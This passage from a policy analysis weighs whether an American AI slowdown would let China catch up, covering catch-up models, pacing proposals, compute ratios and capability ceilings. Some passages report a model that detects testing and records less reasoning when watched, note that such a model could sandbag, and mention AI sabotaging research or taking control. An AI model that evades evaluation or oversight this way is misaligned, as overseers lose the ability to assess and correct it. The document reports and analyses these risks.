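When u is zero, the ratio is 1 and catch-up time equals the raw lead. Sacks's arithmetic is this special case. It holds only if the follower learns nothing from the leader or, in the objection's terms, if the laggards' speed does not depend on the leader. Few people who have studied Chinese laboratories believe that, even among those who think the importance of distillation is exaggerated. But a small u makes little difference. If diffusion supplied half the follower's progress, u would be 1, and a six-month lead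 would last a little over eight months.

### Where the twelve months come from

Gan's catch-up time comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which put the raw American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. The group's reason was that much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods, but it gave no calculation. Gan's model doesn't confirm the estimate, because it takes the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time as given and works out how much the follower must depend on the leader for both to be true.

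That is still useful, because it replaces a guess about time with a claim about how much the follower depends on diffusion, which people can dispute. For catching up to take twelve months, diffusion has to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. If 80% is too high, a six-month lead would last less than a year.

Gan also runs a fuller version, in which research speeds up as models improve. It begins when the leader has an Automated Coder, a model that can do all the work of machine-learning engineering, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from one point to the other. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's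 progress. The results agree with the simple formula, which is some reassurance that the algebra is right but is not evidence about China, because Gan fitted both versions to the same twelve months.

There is some support for the idea that copying stops working near the frontier. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can keep narrowing the gap but is unlikely to take ByteDance past the leader. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Hindustan Times article on distillation compares Chinese laboratories to water-skiers, who may at moments go faster than the boat but never overtake it.

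Chinese laboratories, though, can also make progress on their own. Gan treats the follower's own research as a fixed path, but a laboratory that took Zhang's advice would deliberately raise a and lower u. An American pause might persuade other laboratories to take that advice, since they would have nothing new to copy.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that keeps moving at a speed ν adds ν to the gap each month, so the gap now changes at ν − a − δG. It drifts towards a resting point,

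G* = (ν − a)/δ

where the leader's progress exactly offsets the follower's. If ν is at least a, the resting point is not negative and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller than a, the follower passes the leader sooner or later, unless the leader finishes first. The threshold depends only on the follower's own research, because diffusion disappears once the two are level.

In the worked example, a is about a fifth of the speed at which both countries were advancing, so the leader could run at a fifth of its old pace indefinitely without losing first place. But at any speed below the original one, the gap would narrow and the catch-up time would shorten. At half speed, the gap would settle at about 37% of its former size and the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to under seven, leaving the leader much less time for a full pause later.

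The threshold is very low when Gan expresses it in compute. A leader racing at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, but it needs to keep only about 0.86% of its compute there to stay in front. This is because the follower's own research runs at 13% of the full-speed leader's pace and, with square-root returns, matching that pace takes under 2% of the compute the leader would spend on research at full speed. If the leader keeps only 0.5% of its compute there, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader at the threshold would barely be ahead, since its catch-up time would be close to zero.

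### Four ways to slow American developers

The AI Futures Project has set out four domestic options, which it calls tentative, and it spent less than a week on them.

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for its own use. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on outside customers. The group sees it as a stopgap, since companies could stockpile training data beforehand and people would go on finding ways to run models more cheaply.
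2. Floors on the use of compute, for example at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for it alone and share it with every competitor.
3. An age limit on the models that help with AI research. Companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also postpone the day when a model is capable of sabotaging research or of training its successor to serve its own ends.
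4. A cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and the government would forbid anything above a limit such as 1% a month.

The group would start with the pause and move towards the risk cap, adopting either the floors or the age limit in between. It thinks a well-run risk cap is the best of the four options because it rewards slowing down only where that makes development safer. The cap would also be the easiest to abuse, since a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. The 1% comes from an example in which a full-speed race over 18 months carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and the cap lowers this to about 40% across three companies. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight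 hour, so even its preferred option tolerates far more danger than those rules do.

Two of its members have since worked out a version of the floors. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish, with an auditor's check, how much went into capability research. A cap on that research would follow. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent a takeover, and want to use it to build something more durable.

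### Acting before China agrees

The AI Futures Project would prefer a joint slowdown with China, but it gives several reasons for the US not to wait for one. China may follow suit, because it too wants development to be safe. If it doesn't, the US will have learned how to administer slowdown rules by the time an agreement becomes possible. The US can also speed up again if Chinese dominance looks imminent. And an American slowdown would slow China too, because China would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

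There is some reason to hope that China would follow if the leader slowed down. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If either rushes ahead alone, the chance of human extinction is 50% or 60%, depending on which one it is. If neither does, the chance is 10%. A country has good reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would add at least 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for a world order it prefers, and it may well decline. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint by one side can therefore make restraint the better choice for the other. Carlsmith cautions that the example may not describe the real countries. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush in any case.

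The members of the AI Futures Project are confident that strong pacing is right from around the Automated Coder milestone onwards, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think imposing it today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. All accept that pacing by the United States alone can gain "at most a year or so".

### Rules that slow the leader at the wrong time

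A rule can make the leader's own development safer and still make the world more dangerous. Gan reaches this result by attaching a risk of catastrophe to both countries. Part of the risk comes from having a model of a given ability in use, month after month, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both. Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, and that a full-speed race by the leader alone carries the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe. With the follower racing too, the figure is 80%. The leader's choices then change it as follows:

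| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe from either country | Shortest catch-up time on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 9.9 months |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 0 |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 0 |
| Keeps 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 4.5 months |
| Keeps 0.85% for research and 25% for safety | 67% | 0 |
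| Obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 1.5 months |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 3.9 months |

When the follower is left out, the ceiling and the age limit cut the leader's own figure from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. They fail once the follower is racing because they hold the leader back mostly near the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then draws almost level, and for a while the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period, so the leader passes through the dangerous end more quickly.

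This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice. The group objects that fixed shares gain most of their time at low capability levels, whereas "we care most about slowing down late". Both can be right, because late months are worth more to a leader who has no rival, or whose rival has also stopped, but slowing down then does more harm if a rival is still advancing. The group would set its risk cap at a level the United States could meet while staying ahead, and relax it if China accelerated. The 97% comes from Gan's ceiling, which does not adjust to the follower, so the group's risk cap may do much better.

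In the table, the pause with safety research and the pause that gives everything to customers last equally long, but the first leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe and the second 71%, so in this model the safety work does far more good than the delay. All the figures assume that the first country to finish makes the other's programme harmless, perhaps by some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, a unilateral pause reduces the risk very little. The race carries a 99% risk and the twelve-month pause 94%, because the follower still finishes its programme with weaker safety work.

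### The argument from compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) accepts that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it is compatible with national security. Parrack thinks it is, because the important American advantage is a multi-year lead in compute rather than a lead of a few months in models. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Many experiments have to wait for the results of others, so 3.5 times the compute makes research only perhaps 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, the same rate of return that Gan assumes.

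With this margin, the United States could use part of its lead for safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. Or it could devote twice as much compute to research as China and extend its lead, with the rest left for other uses. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

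If the Americans only matched China's research speed, they would stay ahead, but their lead would shrink toward zero for as long as diffusion continued. In Gan's model, this is the case where ν equals a. To hold a useful lead, the Americans would have to outpace China's research by enough to offset what China still learned from them, or cut off that learning.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a developer down at all, because a steadier pace could avoid setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and by the autumn it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. But nobody knows how many of these setbacks a slower programme would have avoided, and a deliberate year-long slowdown would set a developer back by much more than a few weeks.

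### Why the compute ratios disagree

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from under 4:1 to 16:1, so people can choose a figure that suits their argument. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at 10:1, counting total operations. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses 2024 estimates that give the United States about 75% of the advanced chips suited to AI and China about 15%.

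| Source | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | National shares of advanced AI chips, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | National shares of total capacity | 6.4 to 1 |
| Parrack | National AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | National total of operations | 10 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | National AI computing power | 16 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | Top laboratories, with Chinese rentals abroad | 16 to 1 |
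| Parrack | One leading laboratory against a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 to 1 |

Estimates of the American compute advantage differ partly because they cover different dates, and American companies have been buying chips much faster than Chinese ones. They also differ on whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Chinese, and on how many weak chips equal one strong one. The largest difference comes from whether they compare countries or individual companies. American compute is divided among several rival laboratories, cloud customers and uses unrelated to AI, so a ninefold national advantage can shrink to 3.5-fold between one laboratory and another.

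The two laboratory figures, 16 and 3.5, remain hard to reconcile. ChinaTalk may be comparing groups of top laboratories and Parrack individual firms, but that difference doesn't obviously explain a more than fourfold gap. For a unilateral slowdown, the best measure would be the compute that the strongest laboratory on each side uses for research, which nobody outside the companies knows.

The compute ratios can be used to test the twelve-month estimate. In Gan's model, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. At a ratio of sixteen to one, the follower would have about 6% of the leader's compute, and at 3.5 to one about 29%. Gan also reruns the model for followers that do more of their own research and rely less on diffusion, keeping the raw lead at six months. Interpolating between those results gives a catch-up time of a little over nine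 months at sixteen to one and about seven months at 3.5 to one. Compute is only one input to research, and Chinese laboratories may get less out of theirs, but twelve months still looks like the high end of the range. An American lead of six months would probably last between seven months and a year.

### Restricted inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to face less wind. It uses "drafting" to mean distillation and everything else that makes following cheaper than leading.

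ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American restraint. In the first, the government restricts inputs to AI development, for example by capping research compute or limiting the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a large cut in compute sets a country back fewer steps than one might expect. The Institute for Progress figures imply 3.25 months per doubling, so halving research compute would shorten the lead by about three months, and cutting compute by three-quarters would shorten it by about six and a half. Those figures describe a period when people did most of the research. If models were doing it, fewer chips would also mean fewer researchers, and the loss could be larger.

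In the second case, laboratories keep building models but wait longer to release them. If learning from American models puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American laboratories delay their releases by an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' released models might then change little, and ChinaTalk suggests that the gap including unreleased models might even widen.

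That should be right in the long run, but the first months would be uncomfortable. For a follower that learns only from released models, a longer delay at first has the same effect as a halt. Using the numbers in the worked example, Chinese laboratories would close about 70% of the gap to the best released American models in six months, and the gap would return to its old size only gradually once releases resumed. American companies would lose customers in the meantime, though their unreleased models would keep pulling further ahead as long as nobody stole them.

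ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The argument is stronger for modest restrictions than for a full pause, which neither of its two scenarios includes.

### What could make the lead run out sooner

China could pool its compute. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project imagined that from 2026 China would gather two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's, into one national project, while American compute stayed scattered and the leading American company held 15 to 20%. That company would then have 1.5 to two times the Chinese project's compute. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute keeps pace through its own research alone and catches up in six months, so Sacks's arithmetic would be correct. The AI Futures Project's chip figures are old, and with a national ratio of nine to one, the leading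 company would have closer to three times the compute of a pooled Chinese project. But of all the ways a pause could go wrong, this one requires the least from anyone outside China. The Americans could also pool their compute, but they would first have to change competition law.

If export controls failed and the follower had as much compute as the leader, Gan finds that it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, despite starting six months behind. It could close the gap in less than six months because it would have more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. Parity is a long way off, though *Why America Wins* projects that weak enforcement would reduce the American lead to almost nothing by 2030. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. Anthropic,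 which gains from tighter controls on its competitors, has published a similar warning, with one scenario for 2028 in which the United States defends its compute advantage and another in which it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese firms catch up. A lead is therefore better used in the next few years than saved for the 2030s.

Controls can also lengthen the catch-up time, though in Gan's calibration they add less than measures against copying. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the twelve-month baseline, while halving the rate of diffusion adds almost three. If the follower relied more on its own research, controls would have the larger effect.

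Gan's formula assumes the follower learns gradually, so it does not cover theft of the model itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal weights or methods overnight, and the AI Futures Project agrees that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. Both treat this as a reason to slow down. A company that races produces stronger models to steal, while one that paces itself has time to improve its security, so a slower leader might end up further ahead when capabilities matter most. This holds only if companies use the time for security. A company that paused, changed nothing and lost its weights would be worse off than one that lost them while racing, because it would have no better model on the way. The outcome would then depend on compute.

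A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still regain the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower races and passes it. With nobody left to copy, the follower then advances at 13% of the pace the leader could manage. The leader restarts with three years' more chips, overtakes the follower and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. This result assumes that the follower is as weak on its own as Gan's calibration makes it, which the published compute ratios put in doubt, and that it does nothing decisive while it is ahead.

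## Stopping only models beyond the current frontier

A developer that pauses alone can lose its lead. A ceiling that bound every developer would in principle keep laggards from overtaking the leader, because they could reach the set level of capability but not pass it. Under a freeze in place, each developer would stop at its current level, so if OpenAI were seven months ahead of Moonshot when the freeze began, it would still be seven months ahead when the freeze ended.

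The 2023 letter asked for a ceiling on capability. Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under Barack Obama, has proposed something closer to a full freeze. According to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, she wants the United States and China to stop training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI will stay under human control. Taken literally, this would forbid Moonshot to build a model as good as one OpenAI already sells, so China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States for as long as the freeze lasted. A ceiling would let Chinese labs catch up, which probably makes it easier to negotiate with China but harder to get the United States to accept.

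A ceiling can also rise over time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. Altman added in a post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. He and Brockman give no figure for any threshold and don't say who would enforce them.

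### Where to draw the line

A limit on training compute is the easiest kind to check. Inspectors can count chips and hours, and a developer knows before it starts a training run whether the run is legal. But compute is only one input to a model's capability. A limit set at the size of the leader's last run would stop the leader and hardly affect laggards, most of whom could not afford a run that large. A laggard might even build a stronger model than the leader's without exceeding the limit, by using distilled data and methods that need less compute every year. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute for his proposed law, with the thresholds set by a qualified agency such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He does not propose values for them.

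OpenAI thinks the most promising measure of capability is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text. If a passage has N tokens, and the model gave the i-th token a probability pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own figures.

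A model's perplexity depends on the passage used to measure it, and a model trained on that passage will score too well. Examiners would need text that no developer had seen. Perplexity also mostly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still surpass the leading model in the skills that people worry about.

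Direct tests of dangerous skills come closer to those worries, but they are becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe. They were studying the model's behaviour rather than its abilities, but a model that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly and appear to be below the line. Developers also can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, so the risk assessment Amodei would require whenever a company starts training a new frontier model has to be a prediction.

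*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the other developers, and all of them stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The scheme limits capabilities, but nobody knows where the limit is until a model reaches it. The paper does not specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how to decide whether two models are similar. To limit diffusion, developers would stop publishing related research and would never release the weights of frontier models.

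The Institute for Progress (IFP) would draw the line at the automation of AI research. Experts would identify the automated research activities that carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. However, nobody knows how much automation speeds up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that capabilities have grown faster since its Mythos models, IFP notes, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The proposal also does not cap capability. IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster than it does today, and a lagging company that relied on human researchers could reach any level of capability.

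Amodei has proposed a mild version of the same idea, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI says the proposed law would cover only frontier companies, so a company behind the frontier could immediately use its newest model to build the next one.

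### What spreads below the line

Under a ceiling on capabilities, the gap between leaders and laggards is supposed to close. Chinese laboratories would probably reach the ceiling in seven months to a year, the same time they would need to catch up with a leader that paused alone.

During such a pause, the model that other developers were trying to match would also remain on sale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives another reason why hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its programming skill. When a customer uses Claude to write software, the tools that edit files and run tests mostly run on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees each action Claude takes and can train another model on the sequence. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models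 improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. In China, a grey market resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some resellers sell their users' exchanges as training data. Programming is therefore the skill that spreads most easily, and it is also the most useful for building a model beyond the current frontier.

As laggards reach the capability limit, more developers can cross it. Suppose each developer at the limit has a 5% chance of secretly crossing it in any year, whatever the others do. With three developers there, the chance that at least one crosses is about 14% a year. With ten, it is about 40%. These numbers are invented, and real developers would watch one another, so if they suspected one of cheating, several might follow. Catching up also brings a laggard closer to building a forbidden model. One that is seven months behind has a lot of permitted work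 to do first, whereas a developer at the limit needs only one more successful training run.

Models below the ceiling can still spread, including as open weights, unless a separate rule forbids publishing them. A government might accept a model that three companies run behind safeguards, but not one whose safeguards anyone with enough hardware can remove. Whoever sets a ceiling should therefore ask whether the world could cope if everyone had that level of capability about a year later. A ceiling at the level of Astra, which 80,000 Hours describes as extremely good at hacking, would be hard to defend by that test. Setting a lower ceiling for open-weight models than for closed ones would help. Freezing all developers where they are would also keep open-weight models some months behind, though people would keep copying the ones already published.

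### Setting the line by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 starts from how long a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would need to get from permitted AI models to dangerous ones. Its author counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The approach is based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited the country's uranium enrichment so that it would always be at least a year from having a bomb. That year, called the breakout time, gave other countries a chance to notice and react. The author wrote the proposal quickly, to circulate the idea before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that month.

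The target is a breakout time of at least two to three years, because any estimate could be badly wrong. Enriching a kilogram of uranium takes the same work whether or not a country already has some, but better AI models speed up the building of their successors. Going from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. Slow-moving governments can still respond if an estimated three years turns out to be one, but they may not be able to if an estimated one year turns out to be four months.

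The agreement would limit how capable models may be and how many chips any organisation may hold, and it would ban research into more efficient algorithms. Stricter limits on models would allow looser limits on chips, and vice versa. The author guesses that allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might produce about the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many. Both limits could tighten later. If someone leaked a method that made AI 20% more efficient, the supervising authority might order developers to destroy their strongest models and go back to the previous generation. If someone published the weights of a forbidden model, the authority would reduce the number of chips each organisation could hold.

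New chips would be easier to control than chips already in use, because chipmakers depend on ASML, which sells only about 60 of its most advanced machines a year at $200 million to $400 million each. Nobody monitors the chips already in use well.

The author believes that AI able to improve itself unaided is only one to two years away at current rates, and would destroy the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deletion can't set anyone back further than the best published open-weight model, and the author puts such models six to eight months behind the frontier. Together, these estimates put self-improving AI 18 to 32 months beyond the open-weight level at today's pace. Deletion alone would therefore meet a two-year target only on the more hopeful figures, and would miss a three-year target. Chip limits and the research ban would have to provide the rest of the delay.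 Engineers could also rebuild a model faster than they first built it, and every improvement in open-weight models would shorten the breakout time further.

The author admits that the proposal is underspecified, and the gaps are large. Nobody has a test for breakout time, which is a forecast about a hypothetical team using methods that may not exist yet. The proposal also sets no number for the chip limit. The author does not say which body could order a company to delete its most valuable model, or how inspectors would know that no copy survived. If a developer refused, the author says only that military action would have to be possible. Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018. The author fairly blames politics for the deal's collapse rather than its breakout-time design, but an AI agreement would depend on the same politics.

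### The fear that the leaders stay ahead

Smaller companies raised a different objection in September 2026, that a freeze or slowdown would entrench the current leaders. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. WKAR quotes him as saying that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American competition law, expects locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a leader or go out of business. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and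 distribution.

The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint, calling the American companies' plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Bellamy's argument holds for a freeze that stops every developer where it is, but not for a ceiling at the current frontier, because his institute could spend the pause closing its six-month gap while OpenAI and Anthropic were unable to advance. A ceiling would hurt the leaders more, since within about a year many competitors might be selling something as good as their best product. Part of Frosst's objection still holds, because the leaders would keep their chips, money and customers even if everyone's models were equally good, though they have those advantages without a slowdown too.

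A lawsuit filed on 18 September resembles this complaint but rests on different grounds. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent subscribers across the United States. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's essay. They say this will make paid subscriptions worth less. That could happen whether or not smaller rivals caught up, so the case does not depend on lock-in.

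The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint would therefore cover a ceiling that the laboratories agreed among themselves, but not one set by law. Alaga and Schuett had named competition law as an obstacle in 2023 and suggested that an auditor or regulator could pass on warnings about dangerous models, so that competitors would not have to deal with one another directly. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

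SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused the separation in November. That ruling does not settle whether any agreement was illegal.

### Two objections that pull apart

Bellamy fears that a slowdown would preserve the gap, while Trump and Sacks fear that it would close the gap. They cannot both be right about the same two developers under the same rule.

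| Rule | What happens to the gap | Objection that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer stops where it is | It stays | Lock-in |
| Nobody may pass the leaders' level | It closes, and everyone stops at parity | Catch-up, in a weaker form |
| Only the leaders stop | It closes and may reverse | Catch-up, in full |
| All American developers stop where they are and foreign ones continue | It stays between American companies and closes with foreign ones | Both |

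The objection that a pause lets others catch up is weaker against a ceiling on capabilities, because no laggard can overtake the leaders while the ceiling holds. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep its much larger lead in chips. Its remaining worry would be that a developer that had caught up might break the ceiling and move ahead.

A freeze that applied only to American developers would be open to both objections. Small American companies would be stuck behind OpenAI while Moonshot closed in on all of them. Cohere, whose co-founder is among the critics who warn of lock-in, would also be free to catch up because it is based in Toronto.

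## How better algorithms weaken limits on compute

A limit on training compute is easy to check, but it does not cap how capable a model can be. The limit might forbid any training run that uses more than a certain number of FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. Researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each operation, so developers who stay within the limit can train better models every year. They will eventually be able to reach capabilities that today require a run above the limit.

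In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical rate at which chips improve, would have given only an elevenfold gain.

### More developers, and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. A developer's investment i buys a compute budget b, and the budget produces a model with performance p:

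b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same investment also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. This allows the richest developers to reach capabilities that nobody has had before.

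Without limits on compute, better algorithms help laggards reach the leader's old position but also move the leader forward, so the leader keeps its advantage. Dangerous capabilities therefore appear first in a few large companies and spread later. Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so the leaders have little left to gain and everyone else catches up.

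A legal ceiling on capability would create the same situation deliberately. A limit on training compute would do less, because laggards would still need less compute each year to reach today's frontier, and the leaders would keep improving without exceeding the limit.

Pilz and colleagues also think the kind of coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed would probably work only while few developers had the dangerous capability. In a long pause, the access effect would keep increasing the number of developers able to break it, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even strict international oversight of compute could fully prevent this.

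### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of the yearly fall run from about threefold to sixtyfold, largely because researchers have measured different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell a little under threefold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate is based on about 230 language models and a scaling law that predicts a model's accuracy from its size and the amount of its training text, with added terms that improve with time. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later stages that produced reasoning models. The paper also found that extra compute had contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms had, which is a point in favour of limiting compute.

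Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the combined benchmark scores that underlie Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given multiplication of compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

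e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, which is based on only twelve models. Using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once a developer has reached it. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. On the median line, compute fell sixteenfold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted most showed a 57-fold fall, which he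 rounded to 60. Taking other research into account, he expected about a twentyfold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

Individual lines ranged from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold one. The steepest began with Grok 3, which xAI had trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performed at a similar level and had used far less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that Grok 3 and one of Meta's models accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to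 benchmarks and because reasoning models save training compute by using more compute for each answer. The critic did agree that threefold was too low for catching up.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, calls this evidence "pretty shoddy". The essay's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, counting all stages of training. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

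| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
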